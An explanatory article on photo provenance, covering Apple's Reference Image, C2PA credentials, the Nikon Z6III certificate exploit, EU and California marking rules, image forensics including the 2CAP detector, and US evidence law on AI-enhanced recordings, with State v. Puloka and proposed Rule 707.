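Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned of a "walled-off authentication silo". Apple did not adopt C2PA, the industry standard for signed provenance data, because C2PA data normally attaches to a picture only after capture. As a result, one company makes the sensor, certifies its key, supplies the time stamps, develops the picture, signs it and decides whether to revoke it.

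Viewing a reference image currently requires a device with iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27, so a court or newsroom that uses Windows cannot open one on its own computers. According to Gregory, Apple has promised to support other companies' viewers.

Long-term preservation is harder. Apple chose signatures that should remain secure for decades, but an undeveloped negative can become a reference image only while Apple runs the servers. Someone who stores negatives in case of a future dispute should probably develop the important ones now and save both files. Without Apple, an undeveloped negative still has some value because it contains the sensor's readings in a standard raw format, but an outsider might be unable to prove that the readings are genuine.

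Developers also pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. To limit what Apple can learn, the phone requests time stamps through a relay that hides its internet address, and the servers are supposed to keep the pictures hidden from Apple itself. If the servers work as Apple describes, this arrangement is safer for a photographer in a dangerous place than a signature that names a person or a camera.

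There is a reasonable case for having one company control the whole process. Apple can link each sensor to its phone in the factory, which would be difficult if different companies made the sensor, the phone and the software. It can also revoke bad images centrally. However, a reviewer who distrusts Apple has nobody else to ask.

### The default photo stays edited

TechSpot notes that Reference Image is optional and does not replace the standard camera. Its minimally processed photos will probably look duller than normal ones. Because the owner has to choose the mode before taking a picture, it mainly suits journalists, insurers and inspectors, who know in advance that someone may question their pictures.

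Apple Reference Image works only on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, and only with the main camera. This excludes telephoto shots, where phones tend to add the most detail. By TechSpot's figures, the telephoto camera provides 12 megapixels at 8x zoom. The main camera has 48 megapixels but no magnification, so a distant license plate would be about a quarter as many pixels across. A reference image of that plate would be faithful, but it might be too coarse to read even if the telephoto camera could have resolved the characters. The feature was also restricted in China and the EU at launch, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026).

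The method of Masud and colleagues would suit unplanned photographs better. A manufacturer could apply it automatically to every photo that a generative model has changed, using 180 KB of storage for each, and the owner would not have to foresee a dispute. It lacks Apple's protection against tampering, but the two approaches could be combined. If a phone signed the finished picture and the stored networks together at the moment of capture, a forger could not replace the networks later without breaking the signature. This would be weaker than signing inside the sensor, since an attacker who controlled the phone could still change the picture before it was signed, but it would cover ordinary photos.

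## Reading a provenance label, and what to do without one

Some phones and cameras sign the finished picture. Most follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see the result as Content Credentials. A reviewer who opens such a file may find the line "Media captured with a camera", which would also be true of a photograph in which the phone had changed a character on a licence plate.

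### What a credential contains

A camera or editing program builds a credential in four steps.

1. It writes assertions. In its implementation guidance, C2PA defines an assertion as labelled data representing a statement by someone who creates or processes the file. Every standard credential needs at least one assertion about actions, which records whether the program created the picture or opened an existing one for editing. Another holds a hash of the picture, a short code calculated from the data. If anyone changes even one pixel, the hash no longer matches.

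2. It gathers the assertions into a claim. The claim lists the address and hash of each assertion, as ImgKey's *Assertions and claims* explains, so nobody can swap one assertion for another without changing the claim.

3. It signs the claim with a secret key.

4. It attaches a certificate, which links the matching public key to an organisation. C2PA (2025) chose X.509 certificates, the type that websites use to prove their identity to a browser.

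To check the file, software recalculates the hashes, tests the signature with the public key, and looks up whether the certificate's issuer is trusted.

The signer is normally the company whose software or hardware made the credential, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. Photographers who want to put their own names to a picture need an additional assertion, which that specification defines.

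A valid signature therefore proves who signed which bytes and what they declared about them, but the declaration may still be wrong. Similarly, a notary's stamp proves who swore to a statement and that the text is unchanged, but the witness may be mistaken.

### Signing a wrong character

Suppose a phone's zoom model turns the R on a distant plate into an A. The camera app then saves the picture, calculates its hash and signs the claim. Later checks will succeed because the file still contains the A that the app signed. If somebody who knows the car corrects the letter to an R, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The check detects any change made after signing, including one that makes the picture more accurate.

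Apple avoids this problem by signing at the sensor, although its stated concern is attackers who inject false pixels or alter the picture before the phone signs it. Apple also objects that an attacker could compromise a C2PA file at any point in the chain of edits, and the viewer could not tell. Google accepts part of this criticism. Lynch and Hanna (2025), both Google staff, write in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and that both need the latest security patches.

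C2PA credentials record what a device or program declared about a picture, but they do not guarantee that the picture matches the scene. They can be very useful if the maker declares the right things. When a phone reports its own generative editing, for example, the reviewer learns of a change that a signature over raw pixels would not reveal.

### Digital source types

The most important declaration for a reviewer is the digital source type, a standard label for how the content came about. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, maintains the list. Four of its values matter most for photographs from a phone:

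- A digital capture is a recording of what reached the sensor, as from a simple digital camera.
- A computational capture also involves an algorithm, for instance one that merges several exposures.
- "Edited using Generative AI" marks a picture that somebody changed with an AI tool.
- "Generated by AI" marks a picture that a trained model created.

IPTC added the term computational capture in September 2024 because phones rarely take just one exposure when the user presses the shutter. It wanted to separate the resulting photos from pictures edited by AI "at a human's instruction".

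Capture-time editing fits neither description well. When a phone rebuilds a distant shop sign, a generative model has changed the picture, but the user only zoomed in and pressed the shutter. Google gives its generative zoom the AI-edit label. Another maker could argue that the same process is a computational capture, since the algorithm ran as part of taking the photo.

Computational capture is a broad category. It covers a photo merged from three frames of a still landscape, and presumably also a photo of a dark scene cleaned up with a learned model. The group photo that an Android Authority reviewer suspected of containing blended faces was labeled as an ordinary camera picture. If the phone did blend the faces, the credential was valid but its declaration was wrong.

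The AI-edit label is no more specific. A reviewer can't tell from the source type alone whether the phone filled in the texture of a brick wall or the owner removed a person. The label applies to the whole picture, whereas the mask that Punnappurath and colleagues proposed would show which pixels to distrust.

### Why Google labels every photo

Many companies label only AI-generated content, but Google attaches a credential to every JPEG taken with the Pixel 10's camera app. Lynch and Hanna justify this by citing what researchers call the implied truth effect, in which people who see labels on some AI pictures come to believe that unlabeled pictures are genuine. Google would rather divide media into those with verifiable proof of how they were made and those without.

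This is sensible because it makes a missing label informative. If every Pixel 10 photo starts with a credential, a reviewer who receives a photo without one knows that something happened to the file. When only AI pictures have labels, a missing label could mean either that the photo is genuine or that somebody removed the label.

The rule has gaps once a picture reaches Google Photos. The app adds a credential to any picture the user edits with AI, but after an ordinary edit, such as a crop, it adds one only if the JPEG already had one. A cropped photo from an older phone will therefore still have no label.

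Google also had to protect its users' privacy. If a phone signed every photo with the same key, anyone could link a picture posted anonymously to one posted under the owner's name. A Pixel 10 therefore uses each key and certificate for only one photo. This has a small drawback for investigators, who cannot use the credentials to show that two photos came from the same phone.

### A Pixel 10 credential, line by line

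Suppose an insurer receives a photograph of a dented car door, taken with a Pixel 10. The Google Photos app shows a summary of the photo's provenance label under "How this was made", with the most recent signer first, and a more technical program can show the rest. In the invented example below, the first two lines use Google's wording, and the others put the technical fields into plain words.

| Line in the credential | What the reviewer may conclude | What remains unknown |
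|---|---|---|
| Info by Google LLC | Google's software made and signed these statements | Who held the phone |
| Media captured with a camera | The app declared a camera picture, with no AI-generated parts | Whether the camera was pointing at a real door or at a screen |
| Action: created | The app made a new file and did not open an old one | What the phone did before it saved the file |
| Digital source type: computational capture | An algorithm helped to make the picture | Which algorithm, how many frames it used, and whether it smoothed away a scratch |
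| Time stamp: 3 November 2026, 14:09 | The phone signed the picture at about this time | When the dent appeared |
| Certificate: issued by Google for Pixel Camera | Google checked that the app and the phone were genuine | Whether anyone has since found a flaw in either |
| Signature valid, picture hash matches | Nobody has changed the picture since the app signed it | Whether the picture was accurate when the app signed it |

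The certificate is stronger evidence than the company's name alone. Before issuing one, Google's servers check that the request comes from a real Pixel running the registered camera app, and they check how recently the phone received security patches. The phone keeps the secret key in a separate security chip. Pixel Camera has Assurance Level 2, which was the highest rating in C2PA's conformance programme when Lynch and Hanna wrote.

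The Pixel 10 takes the time stamp from a clock that is separate from the phone's ordinary one and sits in a secure area where the owner cannot adjust it. The phone sets this clock while online and can then keep signing times offline, as long as nobody switches the phone off.

The insurer can reasonably conclude that a genuine Pixel 10 produced this file on 3 November and that the claimant did not edit the dent into the image afterwards. If the claim depends on whether the door also had an older, fainter scratch, the credential helps little, because noise reduction could have removed the scratch before the app signed the file.

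If the credential had the AI-edit label instead, the insurer should ask for the phone's second image, made without generative AI.

### The Nikon Z6III and its revoked certificates

A camera can also sign a picture it did not take. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released firmware that made the Z6III its first product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which is aimed mainly at media organisations and others who need trustworthy pictures. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault, according to a customer notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

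The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, would accept image data from elsewhere. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how he used generative AI to create a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, and inserted it into a raw file with the help of a second Z6III that had no signing certificate. He then used the multiple-exposure mode to produce a signed picture that passed validation. It was an exact digital copy of the AI picture, so it had none of the ripple patterns or other traces that a photograph of a screen might contain.

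Nikon suspended the service, which stopped new users from installing certificates but did not affect cameras that already had one. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking them also withdrew Nikon's backing from every genuine photograph its customers had signed.

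Even a revoked certificate stops a fake only if the checking program looks up the certificate's status and rejects the file. *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle*, published by heise online, reports that other checking sites kept accepting Horshack's fakes. An editor should find out whether a checking tool looks up revoked certificates and rejects the files, and record the tool and the date of the check.

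A forged picture of a street protest would have had the same valid signature as the picture of the pug flying a plane, and it would have been harder to dismiss as fake.

### Labels that disappear

Removing a credential is much easier than forging one. When Android Authority tested a Pixel 10, its reviewer easily stripped the credential but failed to make an AI-edited picture look as if it came straight from the camera, or to make a real photo look edited. The reviewer called these forgery attempts basic, and Horshack's attack on the Nikon was far more elaborate.

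Android Authority suggests looking at the basic metadata that most photos contain, such as the phone's model. If the metadata lists a Pixel 10 but the credential is missing, somebody may have faked the model's name or erased the credential to hide an AI edit. The check is worthwhile, but a credential can also go missing for innocent reasons. Any program that shrinks or recompresses the picture changes the data, so the old hash no longer matches, and a program that does not support C2PA can't sign the new version. A witness who sends a photo through a messaging app may not know that the label is gone.

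A credential can also remain in a file without an editor seeing it. IPTC notes that the Pixel 10 stores the digital source type only in the C2PA data, not in the ordinary metadata fields that newsrooms already use. An editor whose software reads only those fields won't see the label.

Neither of these findings measures how often large platforms keep or display credentials, and platforms have had little legal reason to do either. The EU only encourages them to preserve such marks. From 1 January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and to tell users whether generative AI made or altered the content. According to Orrick (2025), the requirement covers social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging and search services with more than two million monthly users. Until then, a reviewer should treat a copy from social media as unlabelled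 and ask the owner for the original file.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that it came from AI. The duty also covers existing content that an AI system manipulates. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave older systems until 2 December, a grace period that ended this week (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

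Older files will remain unmarked. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, nobody has to add marks to content that was in circulation before 2 August.

The duty has two exceptions that matter for cameras. It does not apply to the extent that an AI system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if the system does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, showed that these exceptions were hard to apply to phones. The law did not define standard editing, and it did not specify whether a substantial alteration meant a large change in the pixels or one a person would notice. Meding and Sorge could not say with confidence whether the exceptions covered Google's Best Take or Samsung's moon photographs.

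The European Commission (2026) has since answered some of these questions. Under its guidelines, standard editing prepares existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent. The Commission exempts noise reduction, sharpening, minor colour correction, and filling in pixels to change a picture's proportions or for "enhanced clarity". It requires a mark for face replacement, for composites that change how a picture represents people or events, and for adding, removing or replacing objects if this changes the meaning.

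When Best Take moves a face from one frame to another, the photo now fairly clearly needs a mark, because the Commission names face replacement as an edit that requires one. If the phone only chose one whole frame, the photo would not need a mark, because the phone would not have generated or altered anything in it.

Generative zoom is harder to classify. Sharpening and pixel filling for clarity are both exempt, and a maker could describe its zoom as either. But standard editing must not generate new content, and Google says its zoom creates new pixels. The effect on meaning also varies between photos. Inventing the grain of a brick changes nothing important, but turning an R into an A on a number plate makes the picture appear to show a different car. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment, and where one system can make both minor and substantial changes, only the substantial ones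 need a mark. A phone cannot make that assessment for a plate it failed to read. The safest course for a maker is to mark every picture the generative model has processed, as Google does.

Some exempt edits, such as blurring faces or deleting the background, could matter a great deal to an investigator. The deleted background may contain the only view of a second car. The Commission also exempts image reconstruction within medical devices, so a scan in which the software has left out a lesion needs no mark under Article 50(2). It exempts transcriptions of conversations, but not AI-generated summaries of text. A clinical note that an AI scribe condenses from a transcript looks more like a summary than a transcription.

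There is also an exception for systems legally authorised to detect or investigate crimes. A picture that police enhance with one may therefore have no mark, although the Commission states that the exception does not affect rules on documenting, disclosing and admitting evidence.

When the European Commission approved the text of its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were ready, even though the duty itself began two weeks later. By 5 November, the guidelines' web page described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, expects national authorities to use them as their main reference.

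Even a perfectly marked file may not show a reviewer what the picture looked like before AI altered it. The law requires that a machine be able to detect that AI generated or manipulated the content, but it does not require the provider to record the earlier version. The Commission confirms that providers need not keep a full history of the file.

### California's rules for cameras and recorders

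California will regulate capture devices more directly, but its rules for them are not yet in force. Its AI Transparency Act has applied to generative AI services with more than a million monthly users since 2 August 2026, a date the legislature postponed from 1 January. These services must put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can seek penalties, but private individuals cannot sue under the act.

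The duty for device makers begins on 1 January 2028 and covers only those cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state on or after that date (Mayer Brown, 2025). Phones already in use are exempt, and people will go on taking disputed photographs with them for years.

Makers will have to give users the option of a hidden disclosure and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including design requirements for capture-device manufacturers*, include it by default. The disclosure must contain the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date, but it need not include what the device did to the recording. A 2028 phone could comply with this part of the law and still attach the same disclosure to a photo of a crisp but invented license plate as to a photo of an accurate one. The version would still help an investigator,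 who could buy the same model and test it.

### Forensic analysis without a label

Many files have no usable credential, so an examiner has to work from the picture itself. Korus and Memon divide the methods into two groups. Methods in the first group look for physical inconsistencies, such as a shadow that points the wrong way or a reflection that does not match, and usually need a person who understands the scene. Those in the second look for statistical traces that the sensor and the camera's software leave in the pixels.

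The best-known trace comes from tiny differences between the cells of a sensor. In simplified form:

reading = light × (1 + K) + random noise

K is a small, fixed error for each cell. If K is 0.01, the cell reads 101 where a perfect one would read 100. An examiner who has the camera can take many photographs of an evenly lit surface and average them. The random noise largely cancels out, and the pattern of K values remains. If the same pattern appears in the disputed photograph, that camera probably took it. If the pattern is missing from one part of the photograph, somebody may have pasted that part in. In 2019, Korus and Memon considered this one of the most reliable forensic tools.

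Modern phones weaken this trace in several ways. When a phone shifts and merges a burst of frames, each pixel in the result combines readings from different cells, so the cells' K values blur together. On older devices, image stabilisation already made it harder to link videos to a camera. A generative model can even replace the sensor's pattern with pixels it generates. An examiner may then find no trace of the sensor in part of a photo and suspect tampering, even though the owner only took the photo.

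Websites also commonly shrink and recompress pictures, which removes many of the traces. Analysis works best on a file straight from the camera, so even without a credential the original is far more useful than a copy from the web.

Korus and Memon also tried to use learned processing to help examiners. They replaced all the processing from raw data to finished picture with a neural network, and trained it both to produce good photographs and to leave traces that would survive shrinking and recompression. This raised the accuracy of manipulation detection from about 45% to over 90%, and most of the gain required only minor distortion of the picture. The traces work much like a hidden watermark. The approach needs the camera maker's cooperation and can't help with existing photographs.

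### The two-channel protocol of November 2026

Most automatic detectors classify a picture only as real or fake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real or Fake*, argue that this puts a harmless change of style in the same category as an inserted object. Their program, 2CAP, has a camera channel that checks for traces of capture and processing, and a semantic channel that analyzes the content of the scene.

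The researchers trained the camera channel to place camera photographs close together in an abstract space and AI-edited versions farther away. The training data included edited pictures paired with their originals, so the program had to learn more than what the scenes contained. The semantic channel is an existing image model, left unchanged. A third part combines the two channels and chooses one of four classes.

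The table shows what each class should typically look like in the two channels. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Class | Camera traces | Scene content | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | Intact | Intact | 0.836 |
| Retouched by AI | Disturbed | Intact | 0.964 |
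| Tampered with in one area | Disturbed | Disturbed in that area | 0.899 |
| Fully synthetic | Disturbed | Disturbed | 0.926 |

The test used 3,200 pictures, 800 in each class. 2CAP reached an overall F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.767 for the best of ten rival programs. Its AUC, which measures how well a program ranks pictures of one class above the rest, was 0.982, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each channel alone reached an F1 score of only about 0.78, which is good evidence that the two complement each other on these pictures.

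The advantage did not carry over to unfamiliar collections. On pictures based on the Flickr8K collection, which the researchers had kept out of training, 2CAP had an AUC of 0.859, while two rivals scored 0.938 and 0.996. On VISION, a separate collection, 2CAP's probabilities were less accurate than those of any of its ten rivals.

Li and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They had looked at the test pictures during earlier development, and they had not trained the rival programs on exactly the same data. All the retouched pictures came from one collection made with one family of tools, so the program may partly have learned to recognise those tools. The four classes were also equally common in the test, whereas nearly every photo an insurer receives is genuine, so even a low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong accusations.

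A reviewer who suspects capture-time editing has a more basic problem, because none of the program's four classes is for photographs that the camera itself altered. A generative zoom picture comes from a real sensor, but its camera traces are disturbed and it may contain one false letter in an otherwise faithful scene. The program could plausibly classify it as retouched, tampered with or genuine, and Li and colleagues did not test such pictures separately. They warn that ordinary processing can also weaken the camera traces, and the camera class already has the lowest score of the four.

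2CAP can also compare a disputed picture with a trusted reference of the same scene. It calculates how similar the two are in each channel and marks the areas of the disputed picture that have no close match in the reference. A general image-and-language model first describes what changed, then receives these measurements and may revise its answer. In a test on 400 pairs, all four models identified the types of change more accurately with the measurements. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 84.4% to 89.8%. The models were already old by November 2026, so newer ones might benefit less.

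The map of unmatched areas is better at finding additions than removals. If someone has deleted a wallet from a photo of a table, every patch of table still has a match in the reference, so the map may show nothing. Swapping the two pictures should help, because the wallet in the reference then has no match in the disputed photo.

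## Deciding whether an altered recording can serve as evidence in court

A US court asks two questions about a recording that software has changed. The first is whether the recording is what the party offering it says it is, which lawyers call authentication. The second is whether the process behind it is reliable enough for a jury to draw conclusions from the result. A photograph can be authentic in this sense even if the process was unreliable. If a witness offers "the picture my phone took at 2.09 pm", a valid digital signature may help prove that it is that picture, even if the phone put the wrong letter on a number plate.

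### The rules on authentication and reliability

Authentication is easy because Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item (the proponent) to produce only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine. Usually somebody who was there testifies that the picture shows what they saw. If nobody was there, as with many security cameras, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the proponent describe the system that made the recording and show that it "produces an accurate result".

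Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, is stricter. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

Courts judge scientific methods by one of two tests, each named after a case. Under *Frye* (1923), which some states still follow, a new technique needs general acceptance among the relevant scientists. Under *Daubert* (1993), which federal courts and most states follow, the judge weighs general acceptance along with whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists have reviewed it.

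The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, says in a draft note on AI evidence that output meeting the reliability standard automatically satisfies Rule 901(b)(9), but that satisfying that rule is not enough to make the output admissible.

### State v. Puloka

The best-known ruling on AI-enhanced video comes from a murder trial in King County, Washington. In 2021 Joshua Puloka killed three people in a fight at a bar. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he said he had tried to calm the situation and eventually fired in self-defence, unintentionally killing his opponent and two bystanders.

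A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, but the video was blurry and had little detail. The court had already admitted it, and the defence also wanted the jury to see a version that its expert had processed with Topaz Video AI, a commercial enhancement program, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro.

Resch recounts in *When AI Invents the Pixels* that the defence expert was a videographer and filmmaker with no forensic training. He testified that the Topaz program could "intelligently scale up the video", sharpen objects and smooth their edges. On cross-examination he admitted he did not know which videos the developers had used to train the model, or whether it used generative AI. He agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

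The prosecution called a certified forensic video analyst, who found that the enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the source. He said the program had added information and removed some of the original. It had also altered shapes and colours, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*. He also said the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, whose members include federal, state and local police agencies, had warned against using such tools in casework.

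The figure of 16 is less damning than it sounds, because conventional software that enlarged the video by the same amount would also have had to calculate about 15 of every 16 pixels. But that software would have used a published formula to calculate them from neighbouring pixels, so another analyst could have repeated the calculation. The Topaz model's output also depended on what it had learned from other people's videos, and nobody in the courtroom could examine that.

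Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version on 29 March 2024. Washington follows *Frye*, and he considered the technique new, so the defence had to show that the relevant experts accepted it. The ruling depended largely on who counted as those experts. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that film-makers widely use the Topaz program, but the judge held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. They had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had no appellate decision or publication supporting the use of such video at trial.

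He also found that the video failed Washington's versions of Rule 702 and Rule 403. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value. He wrote that the program used opaque methods to represent "what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He was also concerned that admitting the video could lead to "a muddling of eyewitness testimony" (SiliconANGLE, *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible*, 2024) and a long side-trial over how the software worked.

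The jury saw only the source video, along with the other evidence. It convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole the following month.

### Rulings since Puloka

The Puloka ruling came from one trial judge and does not bind other courts, but no court appears to have contradicted it. As of December 2025, Resch knew of no published US decision that had approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence, and no appeals court had reversed the ruling. Juries may still see such video, because trial judges decide on many exhibits without publishing an opinion, and if neither side objects there may be no decision to publish.

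The ruling also leaves room for better tools. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually. A developer could work towards that by publishing tests on footage whose true content is known. Such tests would give a judge an error rate, which the defence in Puloka did not have, but they would not help with a detail that left no usable trace in the footage.

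### When the original is already edited

The prosecution's expert could show what the Topaz program had changed because he had the source video. If a phone makes similar changes before it saves the first file, an expert may have no earlier version to compare it with.

The iPhone that recorded the source video in *Puloka* had already processed it with its own software, and according to Duane Morris the video came through Snapchat, a messaging app. If the judge had applied the *Frye* analysis to the phone as well, the source video might also have failed, because Apple does not publish all of its camera software and forensic analysts cannot reproduce every step. Neither side had reason to raise this, and courts could not function if every phone video needed a *Frye* hearing.

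Resch advises defence lawyers to argue that an AI-enhanced video is not a copy of the source. Under Rule 1003 a duplicate is usually as admissible as the original, but it must accurately reproduce the original, which a video with invented detail does not do. This is a good argument against software run after the recording was made, but it is of little use against a phone's own alterations, because the edited file is the first one the phone saved and the party offering it can truthfully call it the original.

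The better approach is to ask what the proponent wants to prove with the picture, because each point calls for different evidence.

| Point to be proved | Evidence that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A car stood outside the house | Testimony from the photographer | The date or place may be wrong |
| The car had a dent in its door | Testimony from someone who saw the door, or an inspection of the car | The dent may be older than the claim |
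| Two people were looking at each other | Neighbouring frames or a video, and the phone's settings | The phone may have combined faces from different moments |
| A distant number plate contained an A | A version without generative AI, and tests of the same phone on known plates | The model may have chosen the letter |

A witness can settle the first two points because they saw the car, but they can only say what the phone displayed for the distant plate. They may even come to remember seeing an A on the plate because they have looked at the picture so often.

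### Authenticating a zoom photograph

Suppose a claimant wants to use a 60x zoom photograph to prove that a particular car left the scene of a collision. The claimant should first preserve the phone, the file as the phone saved it and any second version, and turn off automatic updates. They can then testify about where they stood, when they took the picture and how far they zoomed in. An intact Content Credential would support the date and show that nobody has edited the file since. Together, this evidence is probably enough under Rule 901 to establish that the claimant took the picture there and that it shows a car.

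For the plate, the claimant needs evidence about the phone. If the phone saved a version without generative AI and the letter is legible in it, that may settle the dispute. If that version shows only a smear, the claimant is asking the jury to accept the model's reading of it. A human analyst who offered such a reading would have to satisfy Rule 702, and there is no good reason to hold a phone's reading to a lower standard.

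The claimant could ask the maker these questions. Several are adapted from Resch's list of what to demand when police have enhanced a video and from the checks in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' draft note.

1. Which models could have changed this picture, given the phone's software version, settings and zoom level? Does the file or the phone contain a log of what ran?
2. What did the phone delete, and can the maker reproduce the saved picture from what is left?
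3. Does the model give the same result each time it runs on the same data?
4. Did the training pictures include number plates of this type?
5. How often did the model produce a wrong character in tests on known plates of similar size, blur and lighting?
6. Has anyone outside the company tested it, and may the other side's expert do so?

A maker may refuse to answer some of these questions because the answers are trade secrets, and the legal fees to obtain them could exceed the value of the car. The claimant can instead hire an expert to test the same model of phone on known plates and report how often it shows another letter as an A and how often it shows an A correctly.

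These tests would be much easier to defend than the evidence in Puloka because another expert could repeat them, as long as the same software version is still available at the time of trial.

### Challenging the photograph

An opponent who says only that the phone uses AI will probably fail, since nearly every recent phone does. To make a useful challenge, the opponent needs to name the doubtful detail, identify a feature that could have produced it and show that the feature was probably running. In this example, the opponent could point to the plate, the maker's statement that the phone uses generative AI above 30x, and the zoom level recorded in the file.

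The opponent should next ask for the second version and any raw file. If the claimant deleted them after the dispute began, the opponent can ask the judge to penalise the claimant or exclude the picture. An owner who deleted a blurry duplicate the afternoon it was taken is harder to blame.

Without those files, an expert can shrink and blur other plates to see which would leave a similar smear. For video, Resch suggests looking for text, logos or tattoos that change shape between frames, because some programs generate the detail separately for each frame. A letter that keeps its shape proves little, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake from frame to frame.

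The opponent can object to part of the photograph without asking the judge to exclude all of it. Rule 105 lets a judge admit evidence for one purpose and tell the jury not to use it for another. Here the jury could use the photograph as evidence of the car's colour and position, but not of its plate number. Jurors may find it hard to disregard a plate number they have read, so the judge could also have the plate covered.

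### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers a human expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, thinks the existing rules can handle most AI evidence, including forgeries, but he also sees this gap. In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), he writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

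In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. If a person would have to be an expert to give the same conclusion, the evidence would have to meet the standards of Rule 702. The proposal exempted basic scientific instruments, which would clearly include a thermometer. A phone camera is harder to classify because it measures light like an instrument but may then use a model to estimate what the light came from.

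The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal addressed speculative future needs. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the Committee that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule because it wanted to stop parties from using AI to avoid the checks on human experts.

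Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a rule aimed at predictive and generative programs should name them, because nobody knows what future machines will do. Others wanted standards written for machines, since Rule 702 was designed for people. The Committee replied that separate standards would subject the same AI output to different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

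The Committee also considered whether an expert should always have to explain the AI. Under its redraft, the party offering the evidence ordinarily needs an expert, but in exceptional circumstances can rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The redraft applies only to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side and no longer exempts basic instruments. Its only exemption is for facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. The draft note also recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

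On 7 May 2026 the Committee decided not to advance either version. The redraft would have needed another round of public comment, and the Committee wanted technology experts to examine it first. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for the meeting of 3 and 4 June, as information and not for a vote. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

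The Committee planned to hear from the experts on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). There appear to be no reports that it adopted a rule as a result. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

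Even the redraft would not clearly have covered a phone photograph. The Committee's examples are programs that compare works of art or recognise faces, where the output is plainly a conclusion. A photograph looks like a record of the scene, so a judge might never think of it as an opinion. But a model that turns a smear into the letter A is doing much the same thing as an analyst who studies the smear and concludes that it is an A. The defence could make this argument now, without a new rule.

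Bellin proposes using hearsay law instead, which restricts the use of statements made outside court because the other side cannot question the person who made them. But the Committee thinks hearsay rules probably do not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. A reliability test seems more useful for a disputed number plate, since it would lead the parties to measure how often the phone gets letters wrong.

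### The draft rule on deepfakes

The Committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes (convincing fakes made with generative AI) but is holding it in reserve. A party who alleges that generative AI has fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

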